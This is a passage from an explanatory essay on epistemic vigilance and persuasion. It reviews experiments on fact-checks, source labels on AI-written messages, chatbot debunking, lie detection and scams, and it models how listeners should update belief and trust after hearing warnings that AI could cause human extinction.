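*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* makes that comparison. Its third experiment tested about 400 participants on claims that were new to them. One group saw no fact-checks, a second read fact-checks, and a third read them while under a mental load. When a fact-check confirmed a claim, both groups of readers believed it more than the group that saw no fact-checks. The average belief rating was 4.03 without fact-checks, 5.49 for attentive readers and 5.11 for distracted readers, and the difference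 between the two groups of readers was not significant. When a fact-check called a claim false, attentive readers believed it less than the group that saw no fact-checks, while distracted readers believed it about as much as that group did.

Distracted people did change their minds, which counts against Mercier, and they moved only towards belief, which is roughly what Gilbert would expect. But they did not believe the false claims, although Gilbert's view implies that they should have, since they had read the claims and missed the step of rejecting them. The elaboration likelihood model fits the tuition experiment best, although it is also the model that can most easily be made to fit any result.

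A narrower version of Mercier's rule might still hold. If someone has no opinion on a subject and a fact-checker confirms a claim about it, the claim passes every check that vigilance theorists propose, and accepting it takes little thought. Distraction might make people less likely to accept a claim only when it seems wrong at first and they need an argument, or a reason to trust the speaker, to accept it. Testing this would require implausible claims backed by good arguments, and an audience too distracted to follow the arguments.

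### How far can an expert stretch people's beliefs?

A little algebra shows what it means that people move only about a third of the way towards a stranger's estimate. Suppose that you and a stranger estimate the same thing and that your errors are independent and lean neither way. Let the variance of an estimate stand for how unreliable it is, and write s² for the variance of yours and t² for the variance of the stranger's. You will make the smallest squared error on average if you move a fraction

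w = s² / (s² + t²)

of the way to the stranger's number. If the two of you are equally reliable, w is a half. Moving a third of the way is right only if the stranger's estimate has twice the variance of your own. People who have no reason to think themselves better informed nevertheless behave as if they were.

Both accounts predict that w, the weight people give the stranger's number, falls when that number is far from their own. If w stayed the same, more extreme claims would always move people further. Sperber and colleagues argue that a claim that contradicts a firm belief is a reason to trust the speaker less. Persuasion researchers expect people to protect their opinions by discrediting the source of a message that is too far from their own views. Ilan Yaniv, who studies how people use advice, found in 2004 that people do give less weight to an estimate the further it is from their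 own.

The shift can then rise and fall as the claim becomes more extreme. Suppose someone who thinks people need eight hours of sleep would move a third of the way towards a claim of five hours, a fifth of the way towards three hours and a tenth of the way towards one. The first two claims would each shift the estimate by an hour, and the most extreme by only 42 minutes. The accounts disagree about how extreme an expert's claim can become before the shift starts to shrink.

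Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko ran the classic test in 1966, also using sleep as the topic. Students read an essay on how many hours people need each night, with a recommendation that varied from eight hours down to none. Some were told that the author was Sir John Eccles, a physiologist who had won the Nobel Prize, and others that he was the director of a YMCA. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours, and less when he went lower. Eccles changed opinions more as his recommendation fell to one hour, and less only when he recommended no sleep.

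Every student knew what it was like to go short of sleep, yet a famous scientist could still move their opinions by claiming that one hour a night is enough. A strict reading of plausibility checking would not allow this, so on this point the result favours source credibility. But even a Nobel laureate's influence had a limit, and the man with less authority reached his at a less extreme claim, as both accounts and Bayes' rule predict.

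People can also move their answer towards an expert's without believing the expert. A student who began at eight hours and went a third of the way towards one hour would answer five hours and forty minutes. An experimenter would record a large effect, but the student would still think that Eccles was badly wrong. Questions about amounts allow this sort of compromise. With a yes-or-no claim, people can compromise only by thinking it somewhat more likely than before, and an expert can bring that about even if nobody in the audience accepts the claim.

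### Does the source matter when the arguments stay the same?

Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that the name on an article made a large difference, but they compared names that nearly all their students trusted with names that hardly any did. Vigilance theorists expect the source to matter less when the audience can judge the arguments, and the elaboration likelihood model makes largely the same prediction when people are thinking hard. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this easier to test, because one program can present the case to everyone while the experimenter changes only what people believe about the author.

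Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author. The label was believed by 95% of those who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human one. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change this increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they wanted to share it.

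The message gained about one point less with the AI label than with the human one. Given the sample size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 points in the human expert's favour to 0.8 points in the AI's. A gap of 2.9 points would be about 30% of the average effect, so a modest penalty for AI authors remains possible. Older participants did seem to apply a penalty of around three points. Gallegos and colleagues had chosen policies on which few people held firm views, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference. They suspect that labels would matter more for personal stories than for evidence-based messages like theirs.

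The result was the same for firmer beliefs. Boissin, Costello and Alonso asked 955 people to name a conspiracy theory or other poorly founded claim that they believed, and had a chatbot argue against it with facts and evidence. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. The experimenters also varied whether the chatbot sounded human. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the size of the reduction did not differ significantly between the groups.

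Both results fit vigilance theory, which holds that a good argument can persuade people whoever makes it. But they are weak evidence against source credibility, because the labels compared one expert with another. No participant read that the message came from a lobbyist, or from someone who knew nothing about the subject. Participants also couldn't check everything they read. When a message cites research, readers have to accept that the research exists and found what the author says it did, and participants may have trusted the AI and the human about equally on that.

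Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans, apart from a control group, a short text about AI's effect on the environment, and asked everyone to rate that effect from −100 to 100. A favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. An unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. Persuasion researchers expect the source to matter for a short text on an unfamiliar subject like this one. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups had scientists to rely on. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

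An attack on the source's motives had a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen, and another read that chatbots can be biased in no particular direction and that the companies try to correct this. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The group given the stronger version of this warning also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

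Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw a blank screen, but by only 0.86 after the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced the effect by 28%, and the milder one reduced it by 23%. About 34% of the people who saw a blank screen dropped their belief or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. Both warnings reduced the effect significantly more than the general remark about bias did, and they worked on Democrats and Republicans alike.

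The general remark cast doubt on ChatGPT's competence, whereas the warnings cast doubt on its benevolence. People have more reason to guard against an informant who favours their opponents than one who errs in no particular direction and is only less useful. Both vigilance theorists and persuasion researchers, who treat bias as part of trustworthiness, would predict the difference, and the size of the drop favours neither account.

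The way people resisted the chatbot is better evidence of which account is right. If they had used the warning as a rule of thumb, as in Chaiken's model, they should have made less effort and dismissed the chatbot's points. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. This fits Petty and Briñol's view that people examine a message more closely when they doubt its source's honesty.

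Closer examination need not make a good argument less persuasive, though. In the experiment with the corrupt politician, suspicion made no significant difference to how people judged valid conclusions. ChatGPT was presenting the consensus of academic economists and had been instructed to be truthful, yet suspicion still made its case considerably less persuasive. If people had been separating good arguments from bad ones, suspicion should have weakened a sound case less than it did.

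DiGiuseppe and Robison think that participants were defending their political side, which is closer to the biased thinking that persuasion researchers describe. But some of their results don't fit this explanation well. The warning had an effect whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party line, and the effect was not significantly stronger among committed partisans. Participants may instead have been wary of facts they had to take from a source they thought was against them, as Andy would be if he suspected Barbara of inventing Steve's trips to New York.

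ChatGPT had the same instructions for every group, but unlike a fixed text, it replied to what people wrote, so those who argued more received different answers. Even when people saw a photograph of its maker beside a political opponent, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its effect.

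## Are people as good at these checks as the theory says?

DiGiuseppe and Robison told their participants whom to suspect. In ordinary life, people have to work that out themselves, and critics of epistemic vigilance theory argue that they are bad at it.

### Can people tell when someone is lying?

In a typical experiment on lie detection, people watch videos of strangers, some of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), argued from results like these that Sperber and colleagues had greatly overrated listeners.

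People look for the wrong signs of lying, and few reliable signs exist. In a study covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Michaelian reports that of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite and 35 found no difference. Neither police experience nor a close relationship with the speaker seems to help much in detecting lies.

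Michaelian distinguishes watching for deception from detecting it. Listeners gain only from the lies they detect, so the evolutionary argument depends on their success, but much of the evidence for vigilance shows only that they watch. He says the same about the experiments on children. In one, Olivier Mascaro and Sperber told children that a puppet was a "big liar" who always lied. Three-year-olds still tended to believe it, while children aged four and over concluded the opposite of what it said. The older children could use the warning, but the experiment did not test whether they could have spotted the liar without it.

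Sperber and colleagues had already accepted that a speaker's manner is a poor guide to honesty. They wanted researchers to study how people adjust their trust to the topic, the situation and the person speaking, but a video of a stranger gives viewers almost none of that information. In 2010 J. P. Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw gave participants some of it, and the participants did clearly better than chance. Simion (2024), in *Disinformation, Politically Motivated Reasoning, and Knowledge Resistance*, describes the kinds of information that help. A listener might know that a trusted witness saw a man in a restaurant on the night he says he was at home, or that money stopped vanishing from a bank when one employee went on holiday and started again when the employee came back.

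Mona Simion, also a philosopher, does not think this rescues the theory. She argues that anyone who knows such things has enough evidence to doubt the speaker without needing a special mechanism. She also points out that, of the three experiments, the one that gave participants the least background found no improvement. This is a real problem for vigilance theorists, because listeners often know little about a speaker. Her argument about mechanisms is less damaging. Vigilance theorists think that comparing a claim with what one already knows is a large part of vigilance, so she is mostly disputing whether a special mechanism evolved for it.

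### Honest speakers or watchful listeners?

According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, people are consistently better at recognising true statements than lies, and they catch fewer than half of the lies. Michaelian argues that they go on listening to others because there are few lies to catch. Most people lie rarely, though a few lie a great deal. Lying takes effort, because a liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth and watch how the listener is taking it, and most people also feel bad about it. He thinks this effort and guilt keep speakers honest without much help from listeners.

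Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, offers a rival to vigilance theory's explanation of the laboratory results. According to his truth-default theory, as summarized in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people assume that others are honest, because they usually are, until something such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else makes them suspicious. Levine thinks that people score slightly above chance in experiments because a few liars give themselves away to nearly everyone. Michaelian repeats Levine's comparison with an exam of 100 true-or-false questions. If everybody has to guess on 90 questions and knows the answers to the other ten, the average score will be about 55, however able the students are.

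Trusting by default can be more accurate than trying to spot lies when lies are rare. Suppose one statement in twenty is a lie. Someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. Someone who accepts 60% of true statements and catches 48% of lies, which averages to the 54% found in the laboratory, will be right only about 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.48), mostly because they doubt so many true statements. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, though, and believing one lie about a used car may do more harm than doubting a dozen true remarks about the weather.

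Sperber replied to Michaelian the same year in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). If honesty is largely an effect of vigilance, Michaelian cannot use it to show that vigilance matters little. *How online misinformation works* (2025) explains how vigilance could keep speakers honest even though listeners miss many lies. Over time, people collectively find out about a good proportion of them, which gives speakers a reason to be truthful. That reason is weaker for speakers who only hint at something, because they can later deny having meant it.

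Michaelian comes close to accepting this. He grants that people often discover a lie afterwards, from physical evidence or from someone else, and that known liars struggle to be believed. But he counts only catching a lie in the act as vigilance, and treats later discovery as an ordinary response to evidence. Some of the deterrents he lists also seem to depend on watchful listeners, since a liar who expected people to believe anything would not need to study their reactions. Still, when nobody could ever find out, people should lie a good deal more if Sperber is right, whereas the effort and guilt should keep most of them honest if Michaelian is right.

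Levine's theory also overlaps with Sperber's. Levine argues that hidden motives, inconsistencies and warnings make people suspicious, and vigilance theorists expect people to check much the same things. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, adds that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message holds useful evidence. Researchers still dispute whether people check lightly all the time or only once something has made them suspicious.

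The spelling experiments support constant checking, since nothing prompted those readers to doubt the claims. A game in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* supports it too. Players with weak evidence rejected honest advice from better-informed partners on 13% of trials, and did worse as a result. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. If people believed by default, they should do the opposite. But asking people whether news is true may already make them suspicious, so Levine could explain this result too.

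### Do people watch for status instead?

Joseph Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, agrees that people are vigilant but denies that they are guarding against falsehood. On his reading, the 2010 paper relies on the reasoning that vigilance takes effort, so it must serve some purpose, and that the only purpose it could serve is to keep out false information. Shieber rejects the second step. If that were its purpose, he argues, people would be good at judging honesty and competence, and they are bad at both.

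Shieber's evidence on competence comes from elections. Alexander Todorov and colleagues asked people who knew nothing about candidates for the US Congress to rate their competence from photographs, and the ratings predicted who won. In a similar study by John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas, children's judgements of the photographs predicted the results with more than 70% accuracy. Shieber notes that nobody can tell intelligence from a face, and concludes that voters choose by looks.

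People are much better at judging status. When they saw candid photographs of pairs of colleagues, their judgements of who ranked higher correlated at 0.71 with the truth. They also respond to status without noticing. Researchers have measured the ratio of how much people look at someone while speaking to how much they look while listening. In an American military training programme, it was 1.06 for officers talking to each other and 0.61 for cadets talking to officers. Shieber therefore proposes "Machiavellian vigilance", the idea that humans evolved to keep track of one another's status so that they could protect or raise their own. He thinks this also explains why people would rather talk than listen, which would be odd if conversation were for gathering information.

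But Sperber and colleagues argue that speakers talk to influence listeners, not to gather information, so people should be eager to talk. The photographs are weak evidence about vigilance, because people who can see only a face have no other information to judge by. The election results are more troubling, since voters could have found out more. They still don't show that voters chose by looks, because parties may put forward impressive-looking candidates in places where they expect to win.

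People do use better evidence when they have it. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research showing that people are skilled at tracking how accurate their informants are, and that they find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. Shieber's theory does not obviously explain the effect of funding, because a privately funded scientist need not have lower status.

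Status and knowledge also overlap. Shieber allows that people at a scientific conference may gain status by having new and important information, so anyone who tracked status there would also be tracking knowledge. To separate the two, researchers could pay people for correct answers and let them choose between a high-status adviser who is usually wrong about the topic and an obscure one who is usually right. If most people followed the high-status adviser, Shieber would have a much stronger case.

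### What if speakers can fake the signs of trustworthiness?

Liars can imitate the signs that make honest people seem trustworthy. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, describes an anonymous Twitter account whose owner claimed to be an anthropology professor of Hopi descent at Arizona State University. In July 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19 after her university made her teach in person. The story soon fell apart, and the neuroscientist admitted inventing her. Looking back, some followers saw warning signs: the professor had used stock photographs, and she and the neuroscientist had sometimes answered questions meant for the other. One geneticist who had supported the account wrote that "we should have known".

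Neil Levy, a philosopher, disagrees. The professor was supposedly hiding her identity from her employer, so stock photographs made sense, and she was supposedly in a relationship with the neuroscientist. Evidence about trustworthiness is nearly always ambiguous like this. People who start looking for signs of dishonesty will find them in plenty of honest speakers, and Levy thinks that trying to be slightly more suspicious tends to end in outright distrust. He would rather people relied on the low-level monitoring that Sperber and colleagues describe, which he thinks adjusts by itself as fraud increases. Most academics, for example, have learned to be wary of emails from journals they have never heard of.

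Stel and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, went further than Levy and suggested that distrust can make people worse at judging honesty, because they rely more on mistaken ideas about how liars behave. Levine finds this implausible. He says signs like looking away are unrelated to lying, so relying on them should leave people at chance rather than below it.

Levy's advice is for networks that work well, and he says trusting by default makes sense only while fraud stays rare. When false information is common, people also need a way to find out that they trusted the wrong source. An academic who pays a worthless journal will probably hear about it from colleagues. Someone who believes a false account of the climate may never learn of the mistake, and so have no reason to become more careful.

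### Why do sensible people pay scammers?

*Betting on Scams* (Levy, 2025) discusses the harder case of people who pay large sums because of stories they had every reason to doubt. Eve, who was lonely and had given up her job because of poor health, met "Michael" on a dating app. He said he was a soldier posted to South Sudan by the UN. He then sent a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked her for £5,000 to ship them to England. She did not pay that, but she repeatedly sent smaller amounts, including £1,200 towards a journey to join her. After supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his release, she called the police, who traced his photographs and showed her that he was a fraud.

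Some scams need only a few gullible people to succeed. An email full of obvious mistakes puts off almost everyone, but it costs almost nothing to send, and the few who reply are the ones worth a scammer's time. Levy thinks there are too many scammers for this to be the whole explanation, and that many victims have good judgement.

Levy suggests that such people are betting on a story they think is probably false. Millions of people buy lottery tickets knowing that they will almost certainly lose, although few would stake thousands of pounds at such odds. The difference, in his view, is that a lottery player bets only on the future, while Eve was also betting that someone already loved her. Each payment let her go on imagining that this was true. He proposes an experiment in which a partner with a known chance of lying tells people that they have already won some money. If he is right, they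 should stake more on this being true than on the turn of a card with the same odds.

Levy admits the idea is speculative. It fits Eve better than Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who put $50,000 in a shoebox and gave it to a stranger. The scammers had kept her on the phone for nearly five hours and frightened her with a story about identity theft. She told one of them that she did not believe he was from the CIA. Levy attributes much of what she did to exhaustion and fear. The case could still be consistent with Mercier's claim that tired people stop changing their minds, since Cowles seems to have acted without being convinced. Eve, by contrast, had weeks to think. If Levy's experiment failed, it would be hard to avoid the simpler explanation that she believed Michael and that her vigilance failed.

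### Could anything refute the theory?

Levy's suggestion makes another objection more pressing. Mercier thinks that people who profess strange beliefs but don't act on them hold those beliefs only reflectively. If the people who do act on them, at great personal sacrifice, are only betting, then no foolish belief could ever show that vigilance had failed.

Mercier's defenders can point out that Sperber distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs in 1997, long before the theory of vigilance, and that the distinction covers true beliefs too. There is also evidence that people often don't mean what they tell researchers. Levy describes a study that showed people photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which had more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd, unlike Clinton voters and non-voters. Levy thinks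 these Trump voters were showing support for the president.

In a 2020 US government survey, 4% of respondents said they had gargled with or drunk household cleaners to ward off COVID-19. A later study added questions to catch people who were joking or not paying attention. Almost everyone who reported swallowing cleaner failed these checks, and some claimed to have died of a heart attack. The few others had swallowed cleaner by accident or ticked the box by mistake.

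Not every strange belief can be explained this way. Parents who refuse a vaccine are acting on what they believe about their own child's health. A post on vaccine fears from the Cognition and Culture Institute, whose author regards vigilance as people's normal state, says that such believers seem to have moved to "some form of epistemic recklessness". It would be circular to defend the theory by calling their belief reflective because it was false, or intuitive because they acted on it. Researchers would have to classify a belief before seeing what people did about it. They could do this with Sperber's definition by asking how people came to the belief and what they infer from it.

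The theory would be hard to defend if adults with money at stake regularly followed a confident or good-looking adviser over one with a better record. It would also be hard to defend if a stranger with no argument could get a sizeable share of ordinary people to risk a lot on a claim that contradicted what they knew. The number of scam victims is weak evidence of this, because a scammer who writes to ten million people can make a living from a few hundred. The broadest test would be whether people end up better off using their own judgement than they would by believing everyone. If they didn't, vigilance would not provide the benefit that is supposed to explain why it evolved.

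### Do checks made for conversation work on mass media?

Most of the evidence that vigilance works comes from people judging someone in front of them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees with Mercier that people are not especially gullible, but objects that humans did not evolve among strangers competing to reach them through mass media. Michaelian raises the similar possibility that trusting by default served people well in small groups, where lies usually came out, but serves them badly now that they deal with so many people only once.

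People reading online can't hear a voice, which listeners use to judge a speaker. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* found that the same vocal pattern makes a speaker sound both unsure and dishonest, whatever the language. The study is about who sounds dishonest, so it doesn't show that listeners catch liars. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI-written text may not trigger people's checks on the source, because those checks evolved for human speakers, and may pass their checks on content by imitating scientific writing. The claim about source checks is doubtful, since even preschoolers trusted robots and voice assistants according to how accurate they had been.

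Technical claims are hard to check even face to face. Few people can judge a doctor's medical knowledge, so they rely on coarse cues such as manner, dress or a business card. Mercier admits that he once lost twenty euros this way to a respectable-looking man who falsely claimed to be a doctor. The man said he had lost his wallet and needed a cab, and gave Mercier a card with a number to call for repayment. Mercier explains that once you accept that someone is a doctor, it makes sense to trust him with the money, and that it is awkward to call a stranger a fraud to his face.

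Mercier expects mass audiences without good cues to judge claims by what they already believe, as passengers do with an advertisement on the underground. This would protect people from many falsehoods but also make them reject true claims that sound wrong, including scientific ones.

Simion thinks that audiences now make both mistakes, accepting disinformation while refusing to believe experts, and calls this the "Gullible Sceptic Puzzle". She compares the mind to the lungs, which work properly only in the kind of environment they evolved for. She does not blame the problem on vigilance going wrong, since she doubts that special mechanisms for vigilance exist, and she does not think most people are irrational. A person may reject what scientists say about a vaccine because neighbours who are nearly always right say it is dangerous. Disinformation can also consist of true statements. A newsreader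 who says that scientists disagree about climate change is strictly correct, because a few do, but viewers will assume the disagreement is large enough to be news.

Vigilance theorists can explain the puzzle more simply than Simion allows, since people who check claims for plausibility will accept false ones that fit their beliefs and reject true ones that don't. Traditions of Conflict makes the first half of this point against Mercier, noting that people are credulous about views that match their own. The explanation fits well with Simion's, because people get most of their beliefs from those around them. It also means that the checks can work exactly as Sperber and colleagues describe and still leave people with badly mistaken beliefs.

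The same goes for checks on the source. Simion mentions research that traces vaccine hesitancy in black and Caribbean communities in the UK to distrust of the National Health Service and of medical science. Because these communities have faced discrimination, she argues, their members have good grounds to doubt that their interests come first. Someone who carefully checks a speaker's benevolence may therefore turn down a safe vaccine.

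## What does the theory predict when someone warns that AI could kill everyone?

Sperber and colleagues did not write about extinction warnings, but their general rules are definite enough to infer predictions from. The theory predicts that people will consider whether the messenger knows about the subject, what the messenger gains by speaking, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A warning can also change how much people trust the person who gives it, and the size of that change can be estimated roughly with a simple model. Other researchers who reason from evolution instead expect people to be unusually ready to believe in a danger.

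### Does building AI make someone an expert on extinction?

People who build AI have one of Mercier's two signs of competence, access to the facts, but when they warn of extinction they lack the other, past success. The head of an AI company sees its systems before the public does, so listeners have good reason to believe that person about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. But nobody has a record of successfully predicting human extinction, because it has never happened.

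Sperber and colleagues point out that societies make experts easier to recognise by certifying them. People believe that doctors and accountants know their subjects because better-qualified experts have examined them. The Turing Award similarly helps people recognise experts in computing. No such award exists for judging whether AI could wipe out humanity, a question that depends on biology, weapons and the behaviour of governments as well as on computers.

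Scientists with relevant credentials also disagree. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay responding to the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". One of the four is a vice-president of Google, and the others are academics who work on AI in Montreal. Yet much of their case has little to do with computers. They argue that more intelligent species do not generally wipe out less intelligent ones, and that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They also argue that AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, and that an economy automated enough to do without people would take so long to build that people would have many chances to step in. To judge this case, a listener would need to know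 whom to trust about past extinctions and supply chains.

A careful listener should therefore trust AI builders a good deal about AI's abilities and much less about extinction. But people often go by a general impression, and Sperber and colleagues note that reputations can outgrow the evidence for them because most people who pass on a reputation cannot judge whether it is deserved. Journalists call Hinton a "godfather of AI", and a reader who knows nothing else about him might trust him on almost anything to do with AI. An experimenter could test whether people make the distinction by asking them to rate the same scientist's expertise on AI and on extinction separately.

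### What does the messenger stand to gain?

Sperber and colleagues hold that a speaker can fail the test of benevolence without lying, by being indifferent to the truth. So the useful question for a listener is whether the speaker would give the same warning if it were false. For the heads of AI companies, the answer is unclear, and vigilance theorists' general rules do not settle it.

In one way, these warnings seem to go against the companies' interests. A chief executive who says the company's product might kill everyone invites strict regulation and may frighten off customers. Someone who cared only about profit would have reasons to keep quiet, so a listener might conclude that the chief executive is sincere.

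But a product has to be extraordinarily powerful to kill everyone, so investors may hear the warning as a boast. A company might also welcome regulation that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, or want a reputation for being responsible. If so, its chief executive would gain from the warning whether or not it was true, so listeners would learn little from it.

Listeners can also compare what messengers say with what they do, as Mercier does when he notes that people who accuse the CIA of mass murder seem unafraid of the agency. Richards and colleagues reason similarly about AI researchers. They ask why, if extinction by AI is plausible, we should not stop all AI research now, or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures, and infer that at some level these researchers see extinction as a remote prospect.

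A chief executive who builds AI might still fear it, expecting rivals to build it anyway and hoping to be more careful than they are. But listeners would have to take the chief executive's word for that, and the belief is convenient for the head of an AI company. If the theory is right, they should be more persuaded by someone who gave up a well-paid job because of the danger.

People outside the companies have interests too. A professor might gain attention or research money by giving a warning. Mercier described another possible motive, "burning bridges", to 80,000 Hours. Members of a small group sometimes say things that outsiders find absurd to show the group that they have nowhere else to go. This might fit a lone researcher who warned of extinction when few respected scientists did, but it hardly fits people who signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio. Those who dismiss the danger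 may also have something to protect. A Google vice-president co-wrote the essay against the warning, while the head of Google DeepMind signed the statement, so knowing that a speaker works for Google does not tell a listener which side to expect.

### What comes to mind when people hear the claim?

To understand the claim that AI could kill everyone, people have to think of some AI and some way it might kill them. Many will think of the chatbot on their phone, which helps them write emails, sometimes makes mistakes and has no body. They may also assume that somebody can switch off a machine that goes wrong. Judged against these beliefs, the warning sounds absurd. It should sound less absurd to people who have watched AI do a difficult job without help, because they will judge it against different beliefs.

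Richards and colleagues begin their essay by calling the threat of superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline". Films make the warning easy to understand, since nearly everyone can already picture a machine turning on its makers. They also make it easy to dismiss, either as fiction or as a belief someone could have picked up from films without good evidence.

Some listeners will remember earlier predictions that the world was about to end, all of which failed. This record is weaker evidence against a new warning than it looks, because nobody would be left to remember a prediction that came true. But it does show that people often predict the end of the world when it isn't coming, which is a reason to give any new prediction less weight.

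The 2023 statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which may have helped persuade readers by calling up beliefs that support the claim, as Barbara's mention of Steve's trips to New York did. Readers who thought of COVID-19 were comparing AI with a danger they had lived through. But the statement does not explain what AI has in common with a virus, so readers who could not see the connection had to take the signatories' word for it.

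### What should one warning do to belief and trust?

Listeners who hear an implausible claim from someone they trust can believe the claim a little more, trust the person a little less, or do both. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare mathematical models of this choice in *Formal models of source reliability*. In their opening example, Anna sees a remote acquaintance claim online that childhood vaccines cause autism, which she does not believe. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, to find the claim somewhat more likely.

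One of these models comes from a 2003 book by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In their model, a messenger is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener does not know which. Reliable messengers are always right, so they give a warning if it is true and never if it is false. Unreliable messengers ignore the truth and are equally likely to give the warning either way. The listener needs three numbers:

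- *h*, the prior belief, is how likely the listener thought the claim was before hearing the warning.
- *r* is how likely the listener thought it was that the messenger was reliable.
- *a* is how likely an unreliable messenger is to give the warning, whether or not it is true.

Suppose the claim is that AI poses a serious danger of human extinction, and the listener gives this a 1% chance. The listener thinks the messenger is 70% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable one would give such a warning 30% of the time. (Nobody has measured these numbers, which are only for illustration.)

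In 1,000 such cases, the messenger would be reliable in 700. The danger would be real in 1% of those 700, so reliable messengers would give 7 warnings. Unreliable messengers would give a warning in 30% of the other 300 cases, adding 90 warnings. The danger would be real in 1% of those 90, or 0.9 on average. The listener would therefore hear 97 warnings, of which 7.9 would be true and 7 would come from reliable messengers. After hearing one, the listener should think the danger is about 8% likely to be real (7.9 / 97) and the messenger is about 7% likely to be reliable (7 / 97).

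As formulas, these are

belief after the warning = *h* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*) / (*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*)

trust after the warning = *h* × *r* / (*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*).

The listener now thinks the danger is eight times as likely as before, but has almost stopped trusting the messenger. Trust falls so far because this listener expects a reliable person to give the warning only 1% of the time, compared with 30% for an unreliable one.

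Now suppose the listener had initially given the danger a 30% chance. Reliable messengers would give 210 warnings and unreliable ones would still give 90. Of these 300 warnings, 237 would be true, so belief should rise to 79%. Since 210 of the 300 would come from reliable messengers, trust should stay at 70%. In general, trust falls when the probability the listener first gave the claim is lower than the probability that an unreliable messenger would make it, and rises when it is higher. Here both are 30%, so trust does not change.

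| Prior belief | Chance that an unreliable messenger gives the warning | Belief afterwards | Trust afterwards (70% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 8% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The messenger's interests affect *a*. A listener who thinks the warning would hurt the messenger's company should expect insincere people in that position to give it rarely. If *a* is only 5%, unreliable messengers would give 15 warnings instead of 90, and belief would rise from 1% to about 33%. A listener who sees the warning as an advertisement should expect almost any insincere chief executive to give it. If *a* is 90%, belief rises to only 3.5%. A history of false prophecies is also a reason for listeners to set *a* high.

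Doubts about competence lower *r*. Somebody who thinks hardly anyone can know whether AI will cause extinction might start with only 20% trust and, with *a* at 30%, would end up less than 2% sure the warning is true. Even if the listener began 95% sure the messenger was reliable, one warning would raise belief only from 1% to 39%, and trust would also fall to 39%.

In other models, which Merdes and colleagues trace to David Schum and Judea Pearl, the listener decides how credible the messenger is before hearing the message and does not revise that judgment afterwards. The earlier calculation about Lucy, who was right nine times out of ten, used this kind of model. After a single warning, a listener who kept trust fixed at 70% would reach the same 8% belief in the danger as one who revised that trust. Their beliefs would differ only when the messenger spoke again.

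Suppose the messenger next makes an ordinary claim about AI and jobs. The listener thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and an unreliable messenger would again make it 30% of the time. A listener who still trusted the messenger at 70% would become 90% sure of the claim, but one whose trust had fallen to 7% would become only 56% sure. If people revise their trust as Bovens and Hartmann suppose, a scientist who warns a sceptical audience of extinction loses influence on other subjects too.

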